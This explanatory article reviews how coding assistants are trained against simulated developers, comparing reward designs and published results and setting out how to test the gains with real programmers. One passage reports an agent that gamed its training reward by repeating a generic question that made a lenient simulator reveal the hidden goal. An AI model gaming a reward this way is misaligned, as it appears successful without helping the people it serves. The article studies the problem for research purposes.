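# Testing whether coding assistants trained on simulated developers help real programmers

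## How coding assistants are trained with simulated developers

A coding assistant is a language model that writes and changes computer programs on request. A programmer describes what she wants in ordinary language, the assistant replies with code or a question, and they continue until she has something she can use or gives up. Since 2025, several research groups have trained assistants on whole conversations like this, an approach called collaborative training. Training takes thousands of conversations, far more than anyone would pay programmers to take part in, so a second language model, called the simulated developer, writes the programmer's side. The assistant earns a reward when the code at the end of the conversation works, and it earns that reward more often after training. Only experiments with people can show whether the trained assistant also helps human programmers get more or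 better work done.

### Why an assistant guesses

According to *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), most real sessions with coding agents (assistants that can also edit files and run commands) begin with a brief, incomplete or vague instruction. In *Position*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe what often follows as a "clarification spiral", in which the model starts to write code based on unstated assumptions, the user rejects the result and adds a correction, and the next version contains a new misunderstanding.

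*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) traces this habit to training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an established way to fine-tune assistants, mostly scores one reply at a time and makes high-scoring replies more likely. Suppose a request fits four different programs equally well, and the user wants only one of them. A reply that guesses which program to write has a one-in-four chance of passing the tests, while a reply that asks the user has no chance because it contains no code. Scoring each reply on its own therefore favors guessing, even though asking would lead to the right program nearly every time if the conversation ran for one more turn. Scoring replies for general helpfulness may not remove this bias, since a complete-looking program can easily seem more helpful than a question.

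An assistant can be rewarded for asking a question only if someone answers it. Old chat logs are of limited use because they contain answers to the questions asked at the time, while the model being trained asks different ones. Reinforcement learning also needs a great many trial conversations. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explains that simulated users make this practical. The idea of simulating users goes back to early research on dialogue systems.

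### One pass through the training loop

The details differ between groups, but a typical pass runs as follows.

1. The researchers take a programming problem that comes with unit tests, which are small programs that run a piece of code on known inputs and check the results. Wu and colleagues took theirs from BigCodeBench, a public collection.
2. They put the full problem statement into the simulator's prompt. This is the hidden goal: the simulator has it and the assistant does not. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the simulator. The prompt they print, from the document-writing version of their set-up, instructs it to play a human user who makes little effort, starts with vague or incomplete demands and occasionally gets things wrong.
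3. The simulator writes a vague first request.
4. The assistant replies, the simulator responds in the light of the hidden goal, and so on for several turns. The coding conversations that Wu and colleagues generated as training data averaged a little over five.
5. When the conversation ends, a program extracts the final version of the code.
6. The unit tests run on that code.
7. The test result becomes a number. A terminal reward is a number of this sort that arrives once, at the end of the conversation.
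8. The training algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters so that replies from well-rewarded conversations become more probable, and the loop starts again with another problem.

The assistant gets no instruction to ask questions during training. Asking increases its reward only if the final code passes more tests as a result.

### How CollabLLM scores a reply

A terminal reward covers the whole conversation and does not separate the reply that helped from the one that wasted a turn. CollabLLM therefore gives each reply a score of its own, the multiturn-aware reward, by simulating what could happen after it. Write $g$ for the hidden goal, $m_j$ for the assistant's reply at turn $j$, $t^h_j$ for the history before that reply, $t_{1:j}$ for the conversation up to and including it, and $t^f_j$ for one possible continuation. Then

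$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j \mid t^h_j, g) = \mathbb{E}_{t^f_j \sim P(t^f_j \mid t_{1:j})}\left[ R^*(t_{1:j} \cup t^f_j \mid g) \right]$$

A reply's score is the average reward of the conversations that could follow from it. That average cannot be computed over all possible conversations, so Wu and colleagues estimate it. They have the assistant and simulator continue the conversation from each reply three times, for at most two further turns each time, and average the results.

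The reward $R^*$ of a conversation $t$ has three terms:

$$R^*(t \mid g) \simeq S(\mathrm{Extract}(t), y_g) - \min[\lambda \cdot \mathrm{TokenCount}(t), 1] + R_{\mathrm{LLM}}(t)$$

The first is the task term, which scores the final solution against the reference $y_g$. For code, the reference is the unit tests. The second is a penalty for length in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), which discourages long questions as much as long programs. For coding, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens loses half a point, and the penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens, where it reaches 1. The third is a score between 0 and 1 from another language model, which rates how interactive and engaging the assistant was.

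Wu and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a request for a Python function that tokenizes a text file (splits it into words) using NLTK, a language-processing library. The request does not specify which tokenizer to use or whether to clean up the text first. The untrained model immediately writes a complete function that also lowercases the text and removes punctuation and stopwords (common words such as "the"), none of which was requested. The simulated developer objects later, but the final code still fails. The trained model first asks about the tokenizer, error handling and package installation. Its conversation is shorter, and its final function passes every test.

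The two opening replies score differently under different rewards. A judge model that rates immediate helpfulness gives a higher score to the reply that assumes rather than asks. The unit tests alone give both replies zero, since one contains wrong code and the other contains none. Adding the length and interactivity terms, without simulating future turns, puts the question slightly ahead. The question scores much higher only when the reward includes two or three simulated future turns. The example shows the mechanism clearly, but it is a single case that Wu and colleagues chose for that purpose.

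Researchers can use the scores to train the assistant offline or online. In the offline versions, they first build a fixed data set: at each turn they generate several candidate replies, rank them by multiturn-aware reward, and keep one as chosen and one as rejected. The assistant then learns to imitate the chosen replies (supervised fine-tuning) or to make them more probable relative to the rejected ones (direct preference optimization, DPO). In the online versions, the assistant takes part in the simulations during training, so the scores reflect its behaviour as it changes. Wu and colleagues used DPO for the online versions too, along with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update.

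### What the training achieved in simulation

The starting point was Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. On 600 coding problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the user, Wu and colleagues report these averages:

| Version of the assistant | Pass rate (%) | Tokens written per conversation | Interactivity (judge model, out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.3 | 1,590 | 22.0 |
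| Base model, prompted to ask | 11.0 | 1,510 | 33.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11.7 | 1,350 | 42.0 |
| Offline DPO | 12.3 | 1,350 | 46.7 |
| Online DPO | 13.0 | 1,310 | 52.0 |
| PPO (online) | 14.0 | 1,350 | 40.7 |

The improvement is consistent, and the trained versions achieve it with less text. Wu and colleagues correctly describe the step from 11.0 to 13.0 as a relative improvement of 18.2%, but it amounts to about two more problems in a hundred, and their table gives no margins of error. Instructing the model to ask questions, without any training, delivers more than a third of the total gain. The jump in interactivity is the least surprising result, because training rewarded interactivity directly. Even the best version fails on 86% of the problems. This is an early result on a small model, and it gives little indication of how much a far more capable assistant would gain from the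 same training.

Learning to ask for clarification also made the assistant more likely to ask when it didn't need to. Wu and colleagues gave their coding-trained assistant a set of reading-comprehension questions, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the base model, but it directly answered only 72% of the clear ones, down from 90%. For a programmer, the drop in direct answers could matter as much as the improvement on ambiguous questions, since every needless question is an interruption.

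### How later work changed the recipe

The next method, *SWEET-RL* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), kept the terminal reward but changed how credit is assigned to individual turns. The paper also introduced ColBench, a benchmark with more than 10,000 generated tasks. In its programming half, the assistant has to write a Python function of up to 50 lines from a rough description. The simulator has the reference code in its prompt and explains details in plain language, without writing code. After at most ten rounds, the assistant receives a reward of 1 if its function passes all ten hidden unit tests and 0 otherwise. Before any training, Llama-3.1-8B solves 6.9% of the tasks when it must answer at once and 22.4% when it can talk to the simulator first.

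Zhou and colleagues divide the final 0 or 1 among the turns by training a critic, a second model that is given the reference code and scores each reply. The assistant is trained on these scores without access to the code. Its success rate is 40.4% with this method, compared with 34.4% for DPO on whole conversations and 31.2% when the critic is not given the reference code. All of this training is offline, using 15,000 programming conversations recorded beforehand between two language models, so the assistant never interacts with a simulator during training.

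*InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returned to live simulation on ColBench and addressed a different weakness of end-only rewards. It builds on GRPO, a common algorithm that runs a group of conversations on the same problem (five here) and reinforces those that beat the group's average. When all five score the same, there is nothing to reinforce, which happened in about a third of the groups early in training. InfoPO adds a per-turn reward that measures how much the user's answer changed the assistant's next message, by comparing the probability of that message with the answer in the history and with a blank placeholder in its place. Turns that draw out useful information then earn some reward even if the final code fails. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the ColBench success rate reached 42.6%, compared with 35.2% for the best competing reinforcement-learning method.

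Other researchers changed what the reward contains. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite real bug reports from open-source projects as vague requests, and gave a 36-billion-parameter agent a tool for asking the simulated user questions. They rewarded the agent for task success, which here mostly means finding the functions that need changing and is easier to score than a working repair. The agent also gained a small bonus if all its questions were easy to answer, and lost 0.1 for each question the user could not answer from the original report and 0.5 for each one that would require the user to read code or documentation. Another part of the reward covered the user's stated preferences, such as when to ask questions. A version trained on task success alone did about as well on the task (56.8 against 56.3 for the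 full reward, on a 100-point scale), but it scored 42 for considerate questioning, compared with 76 for the full version, and followed users' preferences less often than before training.

An agent can also learn to exploit the simulator during training. In preliminary runs for *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a cooperative simulator revealed the next piece of the hidden goal in response to any general question, such as whether the user had something to add. The agent soon did little but repeat that question. Training with a stricter simulator fixed the problem. *Asking What Matters* (2026) uses the reward to improve poor questions instead. After supervised fine-tuning, its 8-billion-parameter model still fell back on stock questions and asked about details already in the task description, so a further round of reinforcement learning scored the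 questions themselves against a rubric. The newest method, from *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), first trains the simulator on conversations that real people wrote, then keeps it fixed while the agent learns from it.

### Three kinds of experiment with people

All the results above come from conversations between language models. Researchers can study human programmers using three main designs. In a laboratory study, researchers observe programmers doing assigned tasks. Sun and colleagues ran a small one with 33 participants who had programming experience, while the participants in Wu and colleagues' study wrote documents and no code. A live A/B test randomly assigns a product's users to one of two versions during ordinary use. In a randomized field trial, researchers randomly assign conditions within programmers' own work, such as which tasks they do with the assistant and which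 without it, and measure the results.

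## The claim to be tested and the comparison that isolates it

After collaborative training, an assistant passes more tests with simulated developers than it did before. To get from there to the conclusion that it will help real programmers, one has to accept five premises:

1. Simulated developers respond as real ones do where it matters.
2. The assistant learned to collaborate and did not learn to exploit its partner.
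3. Passing tests stands for what programmers want.
4. The gain exceeds the time programmers spend answering questions and reading.
5. The gain lasts once people adapt to the assistant.

### What would falsify each premise

Premise 1 doesn't require simulated developers to be realistic in every respect, and they aren't. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between 24 simulators and real users on coding and writing tasks. In ColBench the simulator can consult the finished reference code, but Zhou and colleagues concede that a real collaborator might have only a general idea of the product she wants.

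Such differences matter here if they change which assistant performs better, and sometimes they don't. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained customer-service agents with a simulated customer, then blanked out about 40% of the sentences in the customer's replies. The success rate of an agent trained on complete replies fell from 53.9% to 41.2%. Two agents trained on incomplete replies with the same algorithm did no better under these conditions (39.2% and 40.2%), so training with an idealized customer had not put the first agent at a disadvantage. Premise 1 is false if real developers don't know the answer, guess wrongly or ignore the question so often that the trained assistant no longer performs better than the other.

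Premise 2 is false if the lead depends on the particular simulator used in training. An extreme case is the agent described earlier, which learned to repeat a single general question because its simulator always rewarded it. A researcher can look for subtler cases by testing the trained assistant with a different user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this for general conversation in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, using judge models to score the results. They compared an assistant trained on a role-play simulator with one trained on a learned simulator. When the role-play simulator acted as the user, the two assistants scored about the same, 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100. When the learned simulator acted as the user, the assistant trained on role-play scored 72.9 and the other scored 82.5. The weaker assistant may have exploited the role-play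 simulator, or its training may have covered too narrow a range of user behaviour. In either case, its score with the role-play simulator overstated what it had learned.

Premise 3 is false if programmers do not keep more code from assistants that pass more tests. Tests cover only the behaviour somebody thought to check, and a programmer may reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't fit the rest of the project. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found a similar problem outside programming. Its 451 participants worked through tasks with an agent and gave feedback on eight aspects of quality, but the rule-based measure of success missed much of what they reported.

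Premise 4 is false if programmers finish no sooner, and with no better code, when researchers count all the time spent reading and answering the assistant's questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant asks three questions per task and each takes two minutes to read and answer. If the answers prevent a 15-minute rewrite on one task in three, the programmer saves an average of five minutes per task but spends six on questions. Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. *Asking What Matters* found that success on software tasks often levelled off or declined as the number of questions grew. Researchers also need to measure the time directly, not just count questions, because questions and answers vary in length. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, where assistants helped people describe images for an image generator, the trained assistant's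 questions were about 21 words longer than the base model's, and people's answers were about 17 words longer.

Premise 5 is false if the difference between assistants disappears over weeks of use. People who work with an assistant that never asks questions may learn to write fuller requests, and then another assistant's questions would save them little. Conversely, people who can rely on an assistant to ask may write less in their first message.

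Researchers don't need to assume premises 1 and 2 in an experiment with real programmers, because the programmers supply the answers themselves. The premises are reasons to expect a gain. If the experiment finds none, that result alone doesn't show which premise failed. To find out, researchers need records of the questions, the answers, the time spent and the code that programmers rejected.

### The target effect

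The target effect is the exact difference that an experiment is meant to estimate. To define it, take a task $i$ that a particular programmer has to do, and write $Y_i(a)$ for the outcome if she does it with assistant $a$. The outcome might be 1 if she has a program that passes a set of hidden tests within an hour, and 0 if she doesn't. Write $C$ for the collaboratively trained assistant and $S$ for the same base model trained on the same problems and tests, with equal compute, in single turns. The target effect is

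$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y_i(C) - Y_i(S)\,\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a stated population of programmers and tasks. The two quantities inside the brackets are called potential outcomes. A researcher can observe only one of them for each task, because nobody can do the same task for the first time twice. Random assignment gets around this: if chance alone decides which tasks go to which assistant, the two sets of tasks are alike on average, and the difference between their average outcomes estimates $\tau$.

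The value of $\tau$ depends on the outcome, the population and the assistant in second place. Changing that second assistant produces three effects that people often confuse:

- **An assistant against no assistant**, $\mathbb{E}[Y_i(C) - Y_i(\text{none})]$. This is the value of having the tool at all, the kind of effect that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in a randomized trial with experienced open-source developers. An employer deciding whether to pay for assistants needs this number. Large or small, though, it reflects everything about the assistant and how people use it, so it cannot isolate the effect of collaborative training.
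- **A new assistant against an old one**, $\mathbb{E}[Y_i(C) - Y_i(\text{old})]$. A company compares these before a release. The new version may also have a stronger base model, fresher data or a faster server, and the comparison credits collaborative training with all of them.
- **Collaborative training against equal training without it**, $\mathbb{E}[Y_i(C) - Y_i(S)]$. The two assistants differ only in whether they trained on whole conversations, so this comparison alone tests the claim.

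An active comparator is a control condition in which people use another assistant instead of none. The comparison of the new assistant with the old one and the comparison of the two training methods both use an active comparator, but only the second uses one that matches the new assistant in everything except training method.

### Four comparison arms

A comparison arm is one of the conditions to which researchers randomly assign tasks, conversations or people. To separate the effect of collaborative training from the effects of its alternatives, a study needs four arms: the base model with no further training, the base model prompted to ask questions, the model trained in single turns, and the collaboratively trained model.

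Comparing a trained assistant with its untrained base model shows whether training changed anything, but beating the base model is a weak test. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a small assistant with several simulators and two sources of reward, and every trained version did better than the untrained one. It is hard to tell from such a result why training helped.

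The trial includes a prompted base model to test whether a sentence of instructions would work as well as training. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, a prompt achieved more than a third of the gain from training. Bao and colleagues found that prompting helped much less in a set of booking tasks. Their prompt warned the agent that customers' replies might be incomplete, and the agent asked questions five times as often after a reply with missing sentences. Success rose by 1.9 points for the untrained agent and fell by 1.2 for a trained one, while training added 16.8. Without this arm, researchers may credit training with an improvement that a prompt could have produced with far less effort.

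Comparing against single-turn training rules out the explanation that the assistant improved only because it had more practice at coding. Success in conversation takes more than coding skill. The best models in *SWE-INTERACT* solved about half the tasks when they received the full specification at once, but only 25–27% of the same tasks when a simulated user revealed the requirements gradually. Practice can raise the first figure, and the single-turn arm measures how much of that improvement, if any, carries over to the second.

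This arm is also the hardest to build fairly. The model should receive the full problem statement and write its program in one reply. If it saw only the simulator's vague opening request, training would reward lucky guesses and the model would be an unreasonably weak baseline. A five-turn conversation uses far more computation than one reply, so the single-turn model should get several attempts for each conversation to keep compute equal. Researchers also have to decide whether to count the computation that runs the simulator. Counting it gives the single-turn model more training and makes the test stricter. The competing versions in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) share the simulator's prompt, the training data, the method of generating trial conversations and the optimizer, which gives an idea of how closely training runs can match.

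Longer answers and latency (the time a user waits for a reply) are two more rival explanations that need the same care. People may prefer a reply just because it is longer. One participant in the study by Suh and colleagues chose an assistant because its letter was slightly longer, as the participant wanted. Both training methods should therefore apply the same penalty for length. Using the same model size and hardware helps reduce differences in latency, but training can also change how much a model writes before it answers. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, the base model produced 5,563 tokens per task with human participants, much of it hidden reasoning, compared with 2,698 for the trained model. Shorter waits benefit the user but are not evidence of better collaboration. A researcher can delay replies so that they all take the same time, or record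 waiting time separately from working time.

### How a 13-point gain can shrink to 3

Suppose researchers randomly assign programmers' tasks to the four arms and count how many final programs pass hidden tests. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Comparison arm | Tasks passed (%) | Gain over base model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained base model | 40 | – |
| Base model prompted to ask | 45 | 5 |
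| Single-turn training | 50 | 10 |
| Collaborative training | 53 | 13 |

The raw gain splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{53 - 40}_{13} = \underbrace{(50 - 40)}_{10\text{, practice in single turns}} + \underbrace{(53 - 50)}_{3\text{, collaborative training}}$$

A study whose only control was the untrained base model would report a gain of 13 points. The gain is 8 points over the prompted model and 3 points over a model given equal training.

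Even the 3-point difference may overstate the benefit of collaborative training. Prompting added 5 points and single-turn practice added 10. If those gains added up, a single-turn model prompted to ask questions would pass 55% of the tasks and beat the collaboratively trained model. The gains may well overlap, but testing this would only require a fifth arm that adds a line of instructions to the single-turn model, with no further training.

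Suh and colleagues found this pattern in real training runs, though for general conversation rather than code. They trained one assistant on single turns. It replied to recorded conversations between people and chatbots, cut off just before a chatbot's reply, and was scored by the same judges, under the same rubric, as the assistants trained with simulators. The researchers then tested all the assistants with a simulated user that none had encountered in training. The untrained model scored 61.1 and the assistant trained with a learned simulator scored 82.8, a raw gain of 21.7 points. Single-turn training reached 80.9, which leaves 1.9 points of that gain to attribute to training on whole conversations. The best assistant trained with a role-play simulator scored 76.8, which was 15.7 points above the untrained model but 4.1 points below the single-turn one.

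That comparison favours single-turn training, because the recorded conversations contained real users' messages throughout, while the role-played ones contained at most a real opening message. Wu and colleagues found the opposite when they varied the reward for an assistant that helps with documents. Including simulated future turns in the reward led to better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity scores than rewarding each reply on its own. However, the users in that test were also simulated. Their study with human writers compared the base, prompted and collaboratively trained models, but not a model trained with single-turn rewards.

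To detect a 3-point difference between the arms, researchers need several separately trained copies of the assistant in each arm, as well as a large number of programmers. Two training runs with identical settings don't produce equally good assistants. Bao and colleagues trained one configuration three times, and the success rates spread over 6.1 points. If researchers train only one model per arm, a 3-point lead could be luck in training, and adding participants would only make the measurement of those same models more precise.

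### Masking

Masking means keeping people from knowing which condition they are in. A programmer who has heard that one assistant is the new collaborative model may try harder with it or rate it more kindly. Researchers can mask which of two assistants a programmer is using by giving both the same name, interface and response time, but they can't mask whether the programmer has an assistant at all. Wu and colleagues hid their assistants' identities. Suh and colleagues did too, showing two anonymous replies side by side and shuffling their positions at every turn.

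Participants can still recognize an assistant by its frequent questions. One of Wu and colleagues' participants complained that the prompted base model asked the same questions over and over, and another that the trained model asked for information already given. Programmers who have used one assistant that asks questions and one that doesn't will notice the difference, even if they don't know which is the new one. The prompted arm helps because the trained model is then not the only one that asks questions. Researchers can also avoid telling participants that the study is about questions, ask them at the end to guess which assistant they had, and have people who haven't seen the conversations judge the code.

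*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* solved the problem more directly. Both assistants asked a question at every turn until the participant chose to stop, so asking revealed nothing. The study therefore compared the quality of the questions and could not test whether an assistant asks at the right times.

### Switching questions off

If the collaboratively trained model does beat the single-turn model, the cause might still be something other than its questions. It might have learned to guess better what people usually want, for example. A factorial experiment can find out by varying two things at once: the training method, and whether the assistant may ask questions. With invented pass rates again:

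| Training | Questions off (%) | Questions on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 49 | 50 |
| Collaborative | 49 | 53 |

Being able to ask questions raises the collaboratively trained model's pass rate by 4 points and the other model's by 1 point. The difference between these gains, called the interaction, is 3 points, so the collaborative model's whole advantage depends on questions. If its pass rate had been 52% with questions off, the interaction would be zero and the advantage would have come from something else.

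*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* ran a version of this test with simulated users, though it compared the trained model with the untrained base model. The assistant had to recover details that the researchers had removed from a description of an image. When the models could ask questions, the trained model recovered 78.2% of the details and the base model 27.7%. When they couldn't, the figures were 13.6% and 14.8%, so training helped only when the model could ask. Researchers running a coding experiment would have to check whether a model trained to ask questions writes unusually poor code when it is forbidden to ask, because that would make its questions look more valuable than they are.

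Comparing conversations that happen to have the same number of questions is a weaker substitute for random assignment, because the assistant influences that number. Human participants in the image study answered 2.8 questions per task with the trained model and 4.9 with the base model. People who stopped after four questions with one assistant may therefore differ from those who stopped after four with the other. The study's results held with and without an adjustment for the number of questions, but random assignment avoids this problem.

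*Asking What Matters* isolates the effect of questions in a different way, by splitting the assistant in two. One model writes the questions, a simulated user answers them, and a separate coding agent, the same in every condition, does the coding. This agent solved 43.8% of the tasks with complete bug reports and 23.7% with details removed, and the difference shows how much good questions could recover. The agent solved about as many tasks with the trained model writing the questions as with OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 writing them, though the trained model asked 3.0 questions per task and GPT-5 asked 5.1. Coding practice cannot explain that result, because the trained model wrote none of the code.

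## Do simulated developers behave like real ones?

A simulated developer can resemble a real one in three respects. Surface fidelity means that its messages are about as long, as polite and as full of typing errors as a real developer's. Response fidelity means that it reacts to what the assistant says as a real developer would, whether by answering, correcting it, ignoring the question or giving up. Ranking fidelity means that the assistants that do better with the simulator also do better with real developers.

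To put this exactly, write $h$ for a conversation up to and including the assistant's latest turn. Let $P(u \mid h)$ be the probability that a real developer replies with message $u$, and $Q(u \mid h)$ the probability that the simulator does. Response fidelity requires $Q(u \mid h) \approx P(u \mid h)$ for each $h$ separately. Surface fidelity requires much less: a feature such as message length must have about the same distribution under $Q$ as under $P$ once all the conversations are pooled. For ranking fidelity, let $V_P(a)$ and $V_Q(a)$ be the average outcomes of assistant $a$ with real developers and with the simulator. Then for any two assistants $a$ and $b$,

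$$V_Q(a) > V_Q(b) \iff V_P(a) > V_P(b)$$

A simulator can have any one of these without the others. One that replies with messages picked at random from real logs has perfect surface fidelity, but its replies have nothing to do with the questions before them. Another might write long, courteous paragraphs that contain exactly the facts and objections a terse developer would have typed. Ranking fidelity can also be high despite large errors. If a simulator is so helpful that every assistant scores ten points too high, their order stays the same.

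A small error can do more harm than a large one if it affects how assistants compare. Suppose a simulator matches real developers except that it always answers questions, which real developers often ignore. If only one logged turn in fifty contains a question, the error will barely show in a comparison across all turns. Yet it could determine whether an assistant that asks a question at every turn beats one that never asks.

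Premise 1 depends on ranking fidelity, and training needs a stricter form of it than benchmarking does. A benchmark only has to rank existing assistants correctly. Training creates new assistants and favors those that score best with the simulator, so the ranking has to hold for assistants that no person has tried yet.

### Checking a simulator against logged conversations

Researchers can test much of this with records of real sessions. They build the simulator from some of the logs and test it on the rest, split so that no developer or project appears in both parts. A random split by conversation would make the test too easy, because the simulator could learn the habits of developers in the test set, or their projects' file names and conventions, from other conversations.

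They then cut each held-out conversation just before one of the developer's messages and give the simulator everything up to that point, called the prefix. Since the prefix is real, the simulator responds to the same assistant turn as the developer did. The simulator also needs a hidden goal, which somebody usually has to reconstruct from what the developer wrote. If the reconstruction uses messages from after the cut, the simulator can match those messages by copying. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) tested a scripted simulator whose prompt contained the developer's later messages word for word. A judge model still gave its replies only 51.3 out of 100 for similarity to the real ones.

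In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?* (2026), a judge model checked whether simulated and real follow-ups asked for the same things. Of 171 pairs, 60% matched fully, 30% shared at least one requirement and 11% had nothing of substance in common. The comparison left out another 39 of the 210 replays because the developer, the simulator or both had written no substantive follow-up. Excluding them makes scoring easier, but a simulator should also match whether the real developer replies at all. A study of this kind also needs an estimate of how often two real developers would ask for the same things, since they would not write the same next message either.

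Matching one message is easier than keeping up a conversation. When Kim and colleagues had their own simulator write three replies in a row, each following its own earlier ones, similarity fell from 53.2 to 44.9. The next step is therefore to let the simulator complete whole conversations and compare distributions with the logs:

- the length of messages and of sessions;
- the share of turns in which the user corrects or rejects something;
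- how often, and after what, the user gives up;
- how much of the goal the user has revealed after one message, two messages and so on.

Simulated developers should match the range of real developers' behavior as well as the average. A simulator that always writes 40 words has the same mean as a population in which half write 10 and half write 70, but it gives the assistant no practice with either. It is particularly important to compare how much information simulated and real developers withhold, because the assistant's questions are useful only when the developer has left something unsaid. In the replays by Kim and colleagues, a simulator that simply had the developer's goals in its prompt asked for something before the real developer did in 77.5% of cases.

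Finally, researchers rank several assistants using the simulator and compare the order with results from people, preferably people randomly assigned to the assistants. Kim and colleagues ranked five models by replaying 58 recorded tasks, and their order agreed more closely with Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' sessions, than with other published rankings. Five models make only ten pairs, so this agreement is weak evidence. *SimulatorArena* (2025) checked both ratings and outcomes in mathematics tutoring and document writing. For tutoring, it checked whether the simulated student reached the right answer when the real one had. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* used 909 of *SimulatorArena*'s rated conversations and found that simulators trained with its method gave ratings closer to people's than prompted simulators did. However, simulators that agree with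 people about how good a recorded conversation was may still disagree with them about which assistant helps more.

Some researchers instead ask people whether simulated conversations look right. In *Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, human annotators scored the simulator on faithfulness and on adherence to the goal and the coding environment, and gave it perfect marks in 97.5% of dialogues. This result shows that the simulator followed its instructions. Real developers forget requirements and contradict themselves, so they might well score lower on these criteria.

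### Simulated customers and human ones

Two detailed comparisons of simulated users with real people concern customer service, not programming. Both use τ-bench, a public set of tasks in which a simulated customer asks an agent to change orders or flight bookings. The agent must follow company policy, and a program then checks the database and scores the task 1 or 0.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* had 451 people play the customer across 165 tasks, following written instructions, and then fill in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all the tasks, which also showed how much people differ from one another. The researchers ran 31 simulators on the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

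They summarized the results in the User-Sim Index, an average of six scores between 0 and 100. Four of these compare behaviour: communication style, the amount of information per turn, clarification and reaction to errors. Each combines several features, and for a feature with value $M$ in the simulator and $H$ in people, the score is

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a score of about 48 for that feature. The fifth score measures whether the agent succeeds as often with the simulator as with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures whether a model answers the survey the way people do.

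People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More than two fifths of that gap comes from communication style, which may be the least important component for training a coding assistant. DeepSeek-V3.1 came much closer to people in its reactions to errors, scoring 87.6, compared with 93.5 between groups of people.

The agent's success rates are more worrying, because it completed 63.6% of tasks with people but did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching up to 77.8%. Simulated customers tended to supply names, order numbers and dates all at once, and when something went wrong they politely tried another approach, whereas people complained. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. The agent succeeded less often with the four models fine-tuned for user simulation or human-like behaviour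 than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to the models' difficulty in following the role-play instructions, not to greater realism. One of these models sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer-service agent.

The rule-based reward often disagreed with people's feedback. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations that received a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those that received a 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Ratings of efficiency and overall quality were nearly the same for both groups of conversations. Flaws in the benchmark may explain some of the disagreement, since later audits found faulty tasks and rewards in this version. Participants were also playing a role and had no refund at stake, which could have made them lenient. Still, an agent trained on this reward would learn something other than how to satisfy the people in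 the study.

The researchers also tried to improve a simulator by adding what they had learned to its prompt. On 50 tasks, the new prompt made some of the simulator's features more like people's, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the agent's success rates matched the human ones less closely. Correcting the features that are easy to describe can apparently make the simulator's reactions worse.

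Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, studied which people a simulated customer represents. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups, and gave each of them four retail tasks. To choose the tasks, they had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times on each one, then took three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, from no successes in five runs to five. Their measure of calibration error is

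$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_i w_i \left| s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{sim}} \right|$$

where $s_i$ is the success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level. A value of zero means that the simulator predicts the human rate at every level.

For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 points. With them, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulator runs. Luck may explain part of the first result, since a task with a true success rate of 31% will fail five times in a row about one time in six. Luck is a poor explanation for the second, because further runs would tend to move the success rate up from 60% toward the simulator's overall average of 68%. But there were only three tasks at each level, so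 one unusual task can change a result considerably.

An accurate average can hide these errors. The choice of tasks fixed the simulated success rate at 50% across the six levels. With speakers of Standard American English, the agent averaged 50.6%, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, and the calibration error was 11.7 points. A simulator can also represent one group of users fairly well and another poorly. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent averaged 39.4% and the calibration error was 20.3 points. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the error was 13.0 points for speakers of Standard American English and between 15.6 and 18.9 points for participants from the three other countries.

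Seshadri and colleagues also show that surface measures reveal little about whether simulated users behave like real ones. Simulated and human conversations had similar numbers of turns and words per turn, but they failed for different reasons. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations of each kind by hand. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones, while the user alone was at fault in 40.0% of the simulated failures and 62.2% of the human ones. An assistant trained with such a simulator therefore gets more practice at avoiding its own mistakes than at coping with the user's.

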